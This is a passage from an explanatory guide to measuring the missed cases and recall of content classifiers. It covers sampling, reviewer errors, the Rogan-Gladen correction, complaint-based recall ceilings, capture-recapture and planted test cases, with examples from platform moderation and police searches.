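Drawing part of the sample at random increases the standard error only slightly when the scores are good. If the auditor in the three-group example used the optimal division for 2,000 labels and drew the other 1,000 at random, the standard error would rise from 357 to about 368. Random draws help far more when the auditor has relied too heavily on the scores. If the auditor had concentrated the sample on the top group, replacing a third of it with random draws would reduce the standard error from 667 to about 475, and each miss found in the bottom group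 would count as about 800 missed cases instead of 2,667.

The random part of the sample can also reveal kinds of missed cases that nobody thought to look for, and it remains useful if the operator replaces the model that supplies the scores. Whenever Pinterest updates its scoring model, it draws one sample using the old scores, another using the new scores, and sometimes a third that ignores scores, then checks that the estimates agree within their margins of error. Using scores from a model other than the classifier under test may also help, because otherwise the items the classifier misjudges most badly are the ones the audit is least likely to include.

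Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. If a reviewer in the three-group example wrongly labels one harmless message from the bottom group a miss, the estimate rises by 584 and recall appears to fall from 80% to about 72%. When a figure changes suddenly, Pinterest has specialists re-examine the violations that contributed most to it. Rechecking only the violations can remove false ones, but it can't recover real cases that the first reviewer marked harmless, so it can only lower the estimate.

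## Correcting for mistakes by the reviewers

A random sample of 3,000 unflagged items from the million-item collection contains about 2,997 harmless items and three missed cases. People are especially likely to overlook a case when cases are this rare. If reviewers overlook one of the three, the classifier looks better than it is, and if they label a harmless item a case, it looks worse. An auditor can measure both kinds of mistake and correct for them, but the correction is very uncertain when cases are rare, so preventing the mistakes is better where possible.

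### Why people miss rare cases

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in artificial images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

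Professionals miss a lot too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast screening, cites miss rates of 20–30% for mammograms, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites rates as high as 95% for airport baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all these misses, because some tumours and weapons are hard to see however often they turn up. But experiments have found the effect of rarity in trained radiologists and security officers as well as students, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016).

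*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when about half the images contained a target with their performance when 1–30% did. At low prevalence, people demanded more evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more. Low prevalence had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from everything else. The shift in how much evidence they demanded was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but the smallest studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2–5% and few went below 1%, so there is little direct evidence about an audit in which one item in 1,000 is a case.

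The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who keep hearing that "nothing there" was the correct answer come to expect to find nothing. Reviewers in an audit seldom get such feedback, so they may overlook fewer cases than those experiments suggest. They may also flag items that aren't cases. In some experiments, people sorted items into categories without feedback, and as one category became rarer, they began to include items in it that they would previously have left out.

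Boredom may also contribute to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical models, prevalence explained little more about the misses once mind wandering was accounted for.

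Dewis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that prevalence probably also has a direct effect. Their data give another reason for caution. The low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering than the other group after displays with a T, but not clearly more after displays without one, which made up 90% of the displays that group saw. People who have just spotted a T may be more likely to say they were paying attention.

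### From pictures to text

People searching a picture can miss a target because they stop before they reach it. This matters less for chats than for long documents, because a reviewer normally reads the whole of a short message. The harder task is deciding what a message means, such as whether "bring the blue bag" refers to a theft. People's standards for such judgments can loosen as well as tighten.

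Both happened in an Irish lawsuit over the audit of a collapsed insurance company, which Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*. Software gave experienced barristers the documents most likely to be relevant first, so relevant documents became rarer as the work went on. Four barristers worked on one category at similar speeds. In their 35th batches, one marked 3% of the documents relevant, and the others marked 25%, 59% and 100%. Their batches contained different documents but came from the same stage of the search.

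The visual experiments are therefore a good reason to suspect that reviewers of text overlook rare cases, but they don't show how many. An auditor who needs that number has to test the reviewers themselves.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Some obvious remedies have failed. Chen and Howe note that making people search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult task. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports on software that showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. The software seemed to help in one experiment but not in three others.

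A more successful method is to show people targets more often. In a 2007 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers screen 1,000 baggage images, of which 2% contained a target. They inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these, with targets in half of the images in each burst, and gave feedback only during the bursts. The volunteers then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe add that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

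In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether single planted targets (probes) work as well as bursts. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets, whether the extra displays came in one burst or were scattered through the work as probes. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

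The probes helped much less with targets that looked different from them. When students had to find either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the probes. Planted messages about guns and cocaine may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a request for a blue bag.

Airports in many countries already use a similar method. Their software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was planted. The main purpose is to train screeners and monitor their performance, but Becker and colleagues suggest that the method may also help them find real weapons.

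An auditor could add 330 known cases to the sample of 3,000, which would raise prevalence from 0.1% to about 10%. Reading them would take another five and a half hours, and the auditor would have to leave them out of the estimate. The easiest source is flagged items that reviewers have already confirmed, but those are the kind of case the classifier detects. Missed cases found in earlier audits would test the reviewers better.

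### Planted cases or a second reader

Reading planted cases takes time that could go to a second reading of real cases. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each breast screening mammogram, and a third reads it if they disagree. Chen and Howe tested an alternative in which one person reads each image and uses the time saved to read planted images that always contain a tumour. This raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%.

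Chen and Howe tried both methods on students, using soft-edged ovals to represent tumours. With planted images, the students probably found more of the real targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. They were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and the researchers advised against a clinical trial. An earlier experiment with letters had given only weak evidence of an improvement. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, and none of the students had training in mammography.

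False alarms do less harm in an audit than in breast screening, where hospitals have to call healthy women back for more tests. In an audit, an expert only has to check the item again. If planted cases caused reviewers to mislabel 1% of the harmless items in the sample of 3,000, the expert would have about 30 extra items to check. Planted cases may therefore suit audits even though they did not suit breast screening.

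The evidence on double reading is also mixed. If two people each recognised 70% of cases and made unrelated mistakes, together they would catch 91%. But in Wolfe's experiments, two people together missed about as many targets as the better one did alone, because they tended to miss the same ones. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers. It also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer targets when each looked for a different type. In a gang investigation, one reviewer could look for drug deals and the other for thefts.

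An operator can also choose reviewers who are good at finding rare things. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that those who searched well when half the displays contained a target also tended to search well when 10% did (a correlation of 0.67). A short test with many cases can therefore help identify suitable reviewers without making them read thousands of harmless items.

### What the mistakes do to recall

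Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the real cases they read, which matches the 30% miss rate in the original baggage experiment. The table shows what an audit of the million-item collection would find on average, assuming the count of 4,000 flagged cases is correct.

| Reviewers' mistakes | Apparent misses | Apparent elusion rate | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.10% | 80% |
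| Overlook 30% of cases | 700 | 0.07% | 85% |
| Mislabel 0.1% of harmless items | 1,993 | 0.20% | 67% |
| Both | 1,693 | 0.17% | 70% |

Overlooking cases doesn't always distort estimated recall. If reviewers also overlooked 30% of the flagged cases, they would count 2,800 flagged cases and 700 misses, and estimated recall would still be 80%. The distortion arises because reviewers overlook a larger share of cases when cases are rare. With the miss rates from the baggage experiment, they would count 93% of the flagged cases and 70% of the unflagged ones, which gives an estimated recall of 84%.

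### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If an auditor knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, a formula that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests gives the true rate. Let p be the true elusion rate, r the reviewers' sensitivity and f their false alarm rate, the share of harmless items they label as cases. The rate they measure is then:

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

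Solving for p gives:

p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

When reviewers make both kinds of mistake, the measured rate in the million-item collection is 0.1703%. The formula corrects this to (0.1703% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.7 − 0.001), or 0.1006%, which is 1,000 missed cases among 994,000 items.

A real audit has to estimate all three numbers. Dobi and colleagues, who built Pinterest's measurement system, give the approximate standard error of the corrected rate:

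standard error = √(Vₘ + p² × Vᵣ + (1 − p)² × V_f) ÷ (r − f)

Vₘ, Vᵣ and V_f are the variances (squared standard errors) of the measured rate, the reviewers' sensitivity and their false alarm rate. Because p is tiny, uncertainty about sensitivity barely matters, but uncertainty about the false alarm rate counts almost in full. The next table assumes the auditor has estimated sensitivity from 100 known cases.

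| Items in the audit sample | Known harmless items used to estimate false alarms | Standard error, in missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 | 2,810 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,350 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 890 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 430 |

The true number of misses is 1,000, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about recall from the first two designs. With only 300 known harmless items, reviewers would most likely make no false alarms, and the auditor would wrongly conclude there was nothing to correct. The formula can also give a negative number of misses. This would happen in about 12% of audits with a sample of 3,000, even if the auditor knew both error rates exactly.

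Removing the false alarms is usually better than estimating how many there are. In the sample of 3,000, reviewers would label only about five items as cases, and an expert could recheck them in minutes. If the expert made no mistakes, the auditor could divide the number of remaining cases by 0.7 to allow for the ones reviewers overlooked. The standard error would then be about 690 misses, roughly half the 1,350 in the table.

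The reviewers' 70% sensitivity is hard to measure. The auditor can plant known cases in the sample and count how many the reviewers recognise, but planting cases also makes reviewers more alert. If the planted cases are easier to spot than the ones the classifier missed, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the correction too small.

### Why false alarms dominate

At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers see 999 harmless items for every real case, so they have far more chances to raise a false alarm than to overlook a case. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if a labeller wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the apparent cases would be false. Even if the labeller also overlooked a tenth of the real cases, the measured prevalence would still be about 90% too high.

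Missing a tenth of the cases can lower the estimate by at most a tenth, but false alarms can inflate it by any factor if cases are rare enough. With the same labeller and a prevalence of 0.01%, the estimate would be about 11 times the true prevalence. Above a prevalence of about 1%, missed cases would outnumber false alarms and the estimate would be too low.

The calculation applies equally to people and language models. Pinterest compared both with a single trained reviewer, using items that its specialists had labelled. The table shows the differences for one policy, in percentage points.

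| Labeller | Real cases recognised | Harmless items mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Majority of three language-model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |

Pinterest keeps the underlying rates confidential, but a rate that fell by 2.7 points must have started at 2.7% or higher, so the single reviewer mislabelled at least 2.7% of the harmless items in this test. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that would mean about 27 false alarms for every real case. The error rate for everyday content is probably much lower, because test sets tend to contain many borderline items.

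An auditor shouldn't take a false alarm rate from a test set and apply it to an audit. Pinterest estimates the error rates from its daily human checks, which cover the same mix of content as the prevalence figure. It normally publishes the uncorrected prevalence internally, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It writes its instructions to the language model mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of violations the model recognises above a minimum.

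### Blind labelling

Harbison and colleagues argue that people who label an elusion sample have an incentive to mark few documents relevant, and may apply a stricter standard without realising it. If they do, the recall estimate combines cases counted by one standard with misses counted by another. Elusion tests were highly unreliable in the Irish lawsuit.

Blind labelling removes this incentive by hiding from reviewers which items belong to the test. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), Cormack, Grossman and colleagues describe two ways to build blind labels into the review itself, and illustrate both with the same lawsuit. They compare the software's recall with what people would have achieved by reading every document. This is fairer than comparing it with a perfect reviewer, because people reading everything would also have missed some relevant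 documents.

In the million-item collection, an operator could shuffle all 3,000 sampled items into the queue of 6,000 flagged ones, instead of mixing a few hundred flagged items into the sample. Only the auditor would know which items came from which group. About 4,000 of the 9,000 items (44%) would be real cases, so cases would no longer be rare for the reviewers. The operator has to review the flagged items anyway, so this takes no more reading than a separate audit. It may cause more false alarms among the sampled items, but an expert can recheck those, ideally also without knowing which group they came from.

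Reviewers may still be able to guess where a message came from. If every flagged message mentions drugs, a message about someone's holiday probably comes from the sample. Blind labelling also doesn't help if all the reviewers share the same mistaken idea of what counts as a case.

### When experts disagree about what counts

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that every item has a correct label, but experts often disagree about the label. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) re-examines the Redgrave study, which estimated recall at 64% from a sample of the whole collection. An expert labelled 1,000 of the 45,004 documents and judged 73 relevant. The first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert judged relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers accepted. The software selected 97% of the documents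 the expert judged relevant, so most of the shortfall in recall came from this disagreement. Cormack and Grossman have developed their own search software, but these figures do not depend on its performance.

Simple percentages of agreement can hide such differences. Suppose two experts read the sample of 3,000, each finds three cases, and they are not the same three. The experts agree on 2,994 items, or 99.8%, but not on a single case. Overlap is a better measure:

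overlap = items both experts call cases ÷ items at least one of them calls a case

The overlap between reviewers is zero here. It was 0.32 between the expert and the first-pass reviewers in the Redgrave study. Cormack and Grossman cite overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35 between professional reviewers in earlier studies, and 0.60 to 0.81 for one archivist who judged the same documents at different times. In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman (2017) quote an older view that 65% recall at 65% precision is the practical limit for any search, because people agree with one another no better than that.

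Some disagreement comes from vague instructions, which an operator can improve. At Pinterest, specialists who re-examine the language model's false alarms usually find borderline cases, some of which lead Pinterest to clarify its policy. In the Irish lawsuit, paired barristers each read a tenth of the other's documents, so that supervisors could quickly notice when the two barristers' standards began to differ. Agreement ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the category.

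An auditor can have two experts label part of the sample independently, discuss the items they disagree on and write down the rule they settle on. If a real difference of opinion remains, averaging the labels would hide it. Suppose a strict expert accepts 4,000 of the flagged items and three of the 3,000 in the sample, while a more inclusive expert accepts 5,000 of the flagged items and nine in the sample. Recall is 80% by the strict standard and 63% by the inclusive one. The auditor should report both figures and explain which items account for the difference, so that whoever is responsible for the policy or the investigation can decide which standard applies.

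## Learning about misses from complaints, later discoveries and planted test items

People sometimes discover missed cases without an audit. A user reports a post that the classifier left up, or a suspect tells the police about a message that no investigator had read. These discoveries take the operator little effort, but they aren't a random sample, so the operator can't use them to estimate the total number of misses. They do give a minimum number of misses, which puts an upper limit on recall. An operator can also plant known cases and count how many the system finds.

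### Why known misses can't be scaled up

If complaints and later discoveries reveal 100 missed cases in the million-item collection, those cases don't show how many were missed in total. If they are a tenth of all misses, there are 1,000 misses and recall is 80%. If they are half, there are 200 and recall is 95%. The share that surfaces also depends on the kind of case. The victim of a threat may complain, but two gang members messaging about their own theft won't report the message.

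Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. It arises when doctors mostly check the diagnosis of patients who tested positive, so they seldom find those the test missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented screening programme for 500 people. The scan is abnormal for 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan is normal for the other 400, and 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

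Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. The correction scales up each group separately:

cancers among people with abnormal scans = 100 × 50 ÷ 75 ≈ 67

cancers among people with normal scans = 400 × 5 ÷ 40 = 50

recall = 67 ÷ (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

This result depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%, and with one cancer it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real study of an HPV test, which reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no misses. One miss would have lowered that to 70%.

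The correction also assumes that the 40 people were typical of the 400. If their doctors ordered biopsies because of worrying symptoms, there are probably fewer than 50 cancers among the 400. This problem is worse with complaints, because a post's chance of being reported depends on who saw it and whether they minded, and no platform has a record of that.

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem either. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of the 131 patients whose scans were normal or nearly normal, only 57 had the more reliable test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether a clot showed up later, so they would have counted a scan as correct even if it had missed a clot that never caused noticeable trouble.

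Machine learning researchers call the same difficulty selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail. A court can find out whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the records don't show what the jailed defendants would have done. Weighting the known outcomes doesn't fill this gap. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, weighting requires every defendant to have some chance of release, and judges always jail some kinds of defendant. Many missed messages likewise have no chance of being discovered.

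Researchers who can't justify the missing assumptions often settle for a range. For example, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for an algorithm's performance when the judge may have known things that weren't in the records. Known misses can similarly put a limit on recall, with much simpler arithmetic.

### A ceiling on recall

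Three Meta employees have worked out this limit for content moderation. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, compare two numbers. C is the number of posts that a platform left up at first and removed after someone reported them, which it can count from its own records. T is the number of posts that it correctly removed. The platform can't know T exactly, because some wrongful removals never come to light, but T can't be higher than its total number of removals. The true number of misses is at least C, so:

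recall ≤ T ÷ (T + C)

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts automatically and later confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall can't be higher than 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. If successful appeals have reversed 47,000 of the removals, at most 953,000 were correct, and the maximum recall drops to 87.2%. In either case, the platform would have broken any promise of 95% recall. That target can't be met once confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of correct removals.

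These figures are illustrative. The paper by Agarwal and colleagues is theoretical and includes no results from Meta or any other platform, so nobody yet knows how often the ceiling would be low enough to be useful.

The ceiling is valid even though the people who complain are unrepresentative. If few users report posts, C is small and the ceiling is high, but it is still above the true recall. The operator can calculate it at any time, because later reports can only lower it.

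Since the platform doesn't know T, it has to put a maximum for T into the formula rather than a best guess. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals, all correct, and misses five posts, all of which users report. Its recall is 100 ÷ 105, or 95.2%. If an audit estimates that only 95 of the removals were correct, the formula gives a ceiling of 95%, which is below the true recall. The platform should therefore use the upper limit of the audit's confidence interval, or count every removal that nobody has reversed.

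Successful appeals set a similar limit on precision. In the example, the platform has admitted that 47,000 of its 1,000,000 removals were wrong, so precision is at most 95.3%. If it had promised 97%, it would know it had failed once more than 30,000 appeals succeeded.

The ceiling can be far above the true recall. In the million-item collection, where the true recall is 80%, 100 known misses give a ceiling of 4,000 ÷ 4,100, or 97.6%. Complaints and later discoveries would have to reveal at least 211 of the 1,000 misses to rule out a recall of 95%. That could happen on a platform with millions of users but is unlikely in a search of seized phones.

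### When the ceiling is valid

Both counts have to come from the same set of posts. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a separate calculation for each combination of policy, language, market, product, model version and period. If a user reports a March post and the platform confirms the miss in June, the miss is counted with the March removals. Ten reports of the same post for the same reason count as one miss.

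The platform also has to judge the post by the same rules and on the same evidence both times. If it bans a kind of post in April and then removes examples from March, those are not misses. A post is also not a miss if it looked harmless until the person who reported it explained what it referred to, because the classifier never had that information.

T must include every route by which the platform removes such posts, and Agarwal and colleagues consider this the most fragile condition. Suppose another team correctly removed 500,000 more of them, for example by closing whole accounts. The ceiling should then be 1,500,000 ÷ 1,640,000, or 91.5%. If the platform left out these removals, it would calculate 87.7% and wrongly conclude that it had missed a target of 90%.

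Some of the 140,000 corrections may themselves be mistakes, because a reviewer can remove a harmless post after a complaint. If a share δ of the corrections is wrong, the formula becomes:

recall ≤ T ÷ (T + (1 − δ) × C)

With δ at 10%, the ceiling in the example rises from 87.7% to 88.8%. A platform can measure δ by having people judge a sample of the corrected posts again without knowing the earlier outcome. This may be unnecessary, because the conclusion that recall is below 95% would hold unless more than 62% of the corrections were wrong, and few platforms would want to claim that. Agarwal and colleagues suggest publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge for themselves.

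### Why silence proves nothing

If nobody reports a missed post, the ceiling is 100%, no matter how well the classifier works. A platform can also raise the ceiling without catching more cases, by making posts harder to report or by rejecting more reports. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to describe such a result as "no contradiction detected" and to investigate any fall in the number of confirmed misses.

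A user report also doesn't lead to a confirmed miss when reviewers make the same mistake as the classifier. Users reported the Squidward post about the Holocaust six times, but it would not have appeared among the confirmed misses as long as Meta's systems and reviewers kept finding no violation.

Checking complaints against an audit mostly tests the audit. Suppose an audit gives an upper limit of 40,000 wrong removals, with 97.5% confidence, and appeals then reverse 47,000. If the reversals are genuine, the limit was too low. That is weak evidence about the quality of moderation, because a sound audit of a worse system would have set a higher limit. However bad the moderation is, genuine reversals will exceed a sound audit's limit at most 2.5% of the time. Finding out whether a platform performs badly requires comparing the complaints with a target the platform set in advance.

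### Estimating the total from two searches

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. They then make another catch and see how many of those fish have marks. This method, capture–recapture, also works for two searches of the same collection:

total cases = cases found by search A × cases found by search B ÷ cases found by both

In the million-item collection, the classifier found 4,000 real cases. Suppose investigators also search by who contacted whom and find 1,500 real cases, 1,200 of which the classifier had flagged. The classifier therefore found 80% of those 1,500. If the two searches are independent, it probably found about 80% of all cases, which gives an estimated total of 4,000 ÷ 0.8, or 5,000.

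Independence here means that a case found by one search is no more or less likely to be found by the other. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists further conditions: the two searches must cover the same clearly defined population, researchers must be able to recognise when both have found the same case, and every case must have the same chance of being found.

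Epidemiologists use the method to estimate how many patients appear in no database. *Alzheimer's disease*, a study of the Alpes-Maritimes area in France, found 2,594 patients in a national Alzheimer's database and 3,824 in health insurance records, with 856 in both. The formula gives 11,588 patients, about twice the 5,562 in the two sources combined. The researchers considered the sources independent because they did not exchange information.

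But two sources can depend on each other without any exchange between them. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) mentions cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimated total is too small.

Two searches for messages have the same problem if both find the obvious cases. Suppose 3,500 of the 5,000 real cases mention drugs or weapons openly and the other 1,500 use coded language, like the message about the blue bag.

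| | Real cases | Found by classifier | Found by other search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3,500 | 3,400 | 1,400 | 1,360 |
| Coded | 1,500 | 600 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,400 |

Applying the formula to the totals gives 4,000 × 1,500 ÷ 1,400, or about 4,290 cases. The investigators would conclude that the classifier had missed fewer than 300 cases and that its recall was 93%, when it had actually missed 1,000 and its recall was 80%. If both searches found only open messages, the coded ones would not affect the estimate.

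Investigators could get the right answer by applying the formula to each row separately, but they would have to know which differences between cases matter. The Alzheimer's researchers applied it separately by age and sex, which raised their estimate slightly, to 11,945. They could not do the same for differences their data didn't record.

Using two language models as the two searches is particularly risky, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spotting criminal messages is a different task from forecasting, so the correlation between models' errors may be weaker or stronger in that work.

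A third search can reveal some kinds of dependence, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources. The researcher then has to choose a statistical model of how the sources are related, and this choice can change the estimate a great deal. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models that estimated how many articles literature reviews had overlooked. They gave 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for another.

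### Using a random sample as the other search

The dependence disappears if one of the searches is a random sample that people label correctly. Obvious and coded cases then have the same chance of being in the sample, so it doesn't matter how selective the other search was. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, apply this idea to breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported some of the patients whose cancer returned, and researchers checked the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random. The simplest version of the estimate is:

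total cases = cases already known + new cases in the sample ÷ share of items sampled

For the random sample of 3,000 unflagged items, this gives 4,000 + 3 ÷ (3,000 ÷ 994,000), or 4,994 cases. The elusion test uses the same calculation.

The formula also shows how to combine complaints with an audit. Suppose the operator has already confirmed 300 of the 1,000 misses through complaints. It can add these to the known cases and use the sample to estimate only the other 700. With 3,000 labels, the standard error falls from about 575 misses to about 480. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes a similar design for disease testing. It advises drawing the random sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that being picked doesn't affect who volunteers. An operator could likewise wait until most complaints have arrived before drawing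 its sample.

Agarwal and colleagues reject capture–recapture for appeals and audits, arguing that people are more likely to appeal glaring mistakes and auditors are also more likely to recognise them. This is a good objection if auditors overlook subtle mistakes, as reviewers often do. It doesn't apply if the audit uses a random sample with accurate labels, although appeals and audits may still find too few of the same cases for a useful estimate.

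### Planting known cases

An operator can also create cases and see what happens to them. These cases enter at the start and go through every stage a real case would, unlike the planted items that keep reviewers alert. For example, investigators could add 200 invented messages about thefts to a test copy of the seized phones' data.

| Stage | Planted messages left |
|---|---|
| Added to the phones | 200 |
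| Software extracts the text | 190 |
| Classifier flags the message | 150 |
| Reviewer opens the message | 144 |
| Reviewer confirms it as a case | 120 |

The whole process found 60% of the planted messages, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A test of the classifier alone would have shown a detection rate of 79% (150 of 190). The table also shows where the process could be improved. The classifier missed 40 messages, reviewers dismissed 24, faulty text extraction lost ten and an overlong queue lost six.

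Planting also saves reading. To find 200 real cases at random in the million-item collection, people would have to read about 40,000 items.

But the result applies only to cases like the planted ones. In the example with open and coded messages, the classifier found 97% of the open messages and 40% of the coded ones. An investigator who planted only open messages would estimate its recall at about 97%, when it is actually 80%. Planting seven open messages for every three coded ones would give the right answer, but the investigator would need to know the proportions among the real cases, including those nobody has found. Reporting a separate result for each kind of message is safer.

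The source of the planted cases also affects the result. Messages the classifier flagged in an earlier investigation are too easy for it, while misses from past audits and complaints can make it look worse than it is. Experienced investigators can write new messages, but these will reflect the codes they already know.

Planted cases also need realistic surroundings. A message about a theft may stand out if it comes from a contact who has never written before. On a public platform, the operator would have to hide planted posts from users to avoid spreading harmful material, so the test would leave out user reports.

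The actors in the Cambridge trial of live face recognition were planted cases of this kind, and the cameras recognised about half of them. Ordinary use doesn't show what share of wanted people the cameras recognise. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the supplier's claim that the system scanned 353,000 faces without a false match after deployments resumed in April 2026. Those figures are consistent with the cameras recognising every wanted person who passed or only half of them.

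The trial's average still depends on who the actors were and how they behaved. A wanted person may look down or wear a hood, and the cameras may recognise some groups more easily than others. Essex Police (2026) reports that recognition rates were highest among Black men in both the Cambridge and laboratory tests, although the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge trial.

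Investigators have to keep a separate record of everything they plant, so nobody mistakes an invented message for evidence. As with random samples, they need new test items after each round of improvements.

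## Judging a platform's moderation figures

Platforms regularly report on the posts they remove, and regulators, auditors and journalists use these reports to judge how well moderation works. Most of the figures describe what the platform found. To work out the share of violating posts it missed, a reader needs an estimate of how many stayed up and a count of the correct removals from the same period.

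### What each figure shows about misses

Suppose the million-item collection is one month of posts, and the platform removes everything the classifier flags. Its report might contain these figures:

| Published figure | Value | What it shows about the 1,000 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 6,000 | Nothing |
| Removals reversed on appeal | 300 of 1,000 appeals | Nothing |
| Reported posts that the platform first left up and later removed | 100 | There were at least 100 |
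| Prevalence among visible posts | 0.1% | There were about 1,000 |
| Recall | 80% | They were a fifth of all violating posts |

Removal counts are the easiest figures to misread. Wei and colleagues point out that removals of hate speech can rise because there is more hate speech, the platform moderates more, or it has changed its policy. If a platform correctly removes 4,000 of 5,000 violating posts one month and 8,000 of 16,000 the next, correct removals double while recall falls from 80% to 50%.

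Appeals mostly reveal false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures published in February 2026, after two years of the Digital Services Act. Users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. That rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people tend to contest the ones they think are mistakes. Users can also complain when a platform refuses to remove a post, and the total doesn't separate these misses from false alarms. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but they handled only about 1,800 disputes, all from people determined enough to go that far.

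Prevalence, the share of visible content that is harmful, comes closest to measuring misses, but it doesn't show how much harmful content the platform caught. Suppose 1,000 of a million visible posts are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. Recall is 80% if the platform correctly removed another 4,000 posts, but 20% if it removed only 250. In 2024, Wei and colleagues knew of only three companies that published prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

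### Working out recall from prevalence and removals

If the prevalence figure covers only the posts still visible after moderation, it is an elusion rate, and the earlier formula for recall applies:

recall = correct removals ÷ (correct removals + prevalence × visible posts)

If the figure covers all posts, including those the platform removed, the formula is simpler:

recall = correct removals ÷ (prevalence × all posts)

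In the example, prevalence is then 0.5%, and recall is 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 80%. Using the visible prevalence of 0.1% instead would give an impossible recall of 400%. The same mistake is harder to spot with a poor classifier. If the platform had correctly removed only 250 posts and visible prevalence were still 0.1%, the mistake would give a recall of 25% instead of 20%.

Both formulas need the number of correct removals, which is total removals multiplied by precision. Without a precision figure, using total removals instead gives an upper limit on recall, which in the example is 6,000 ÷ 7,000, or 86%.

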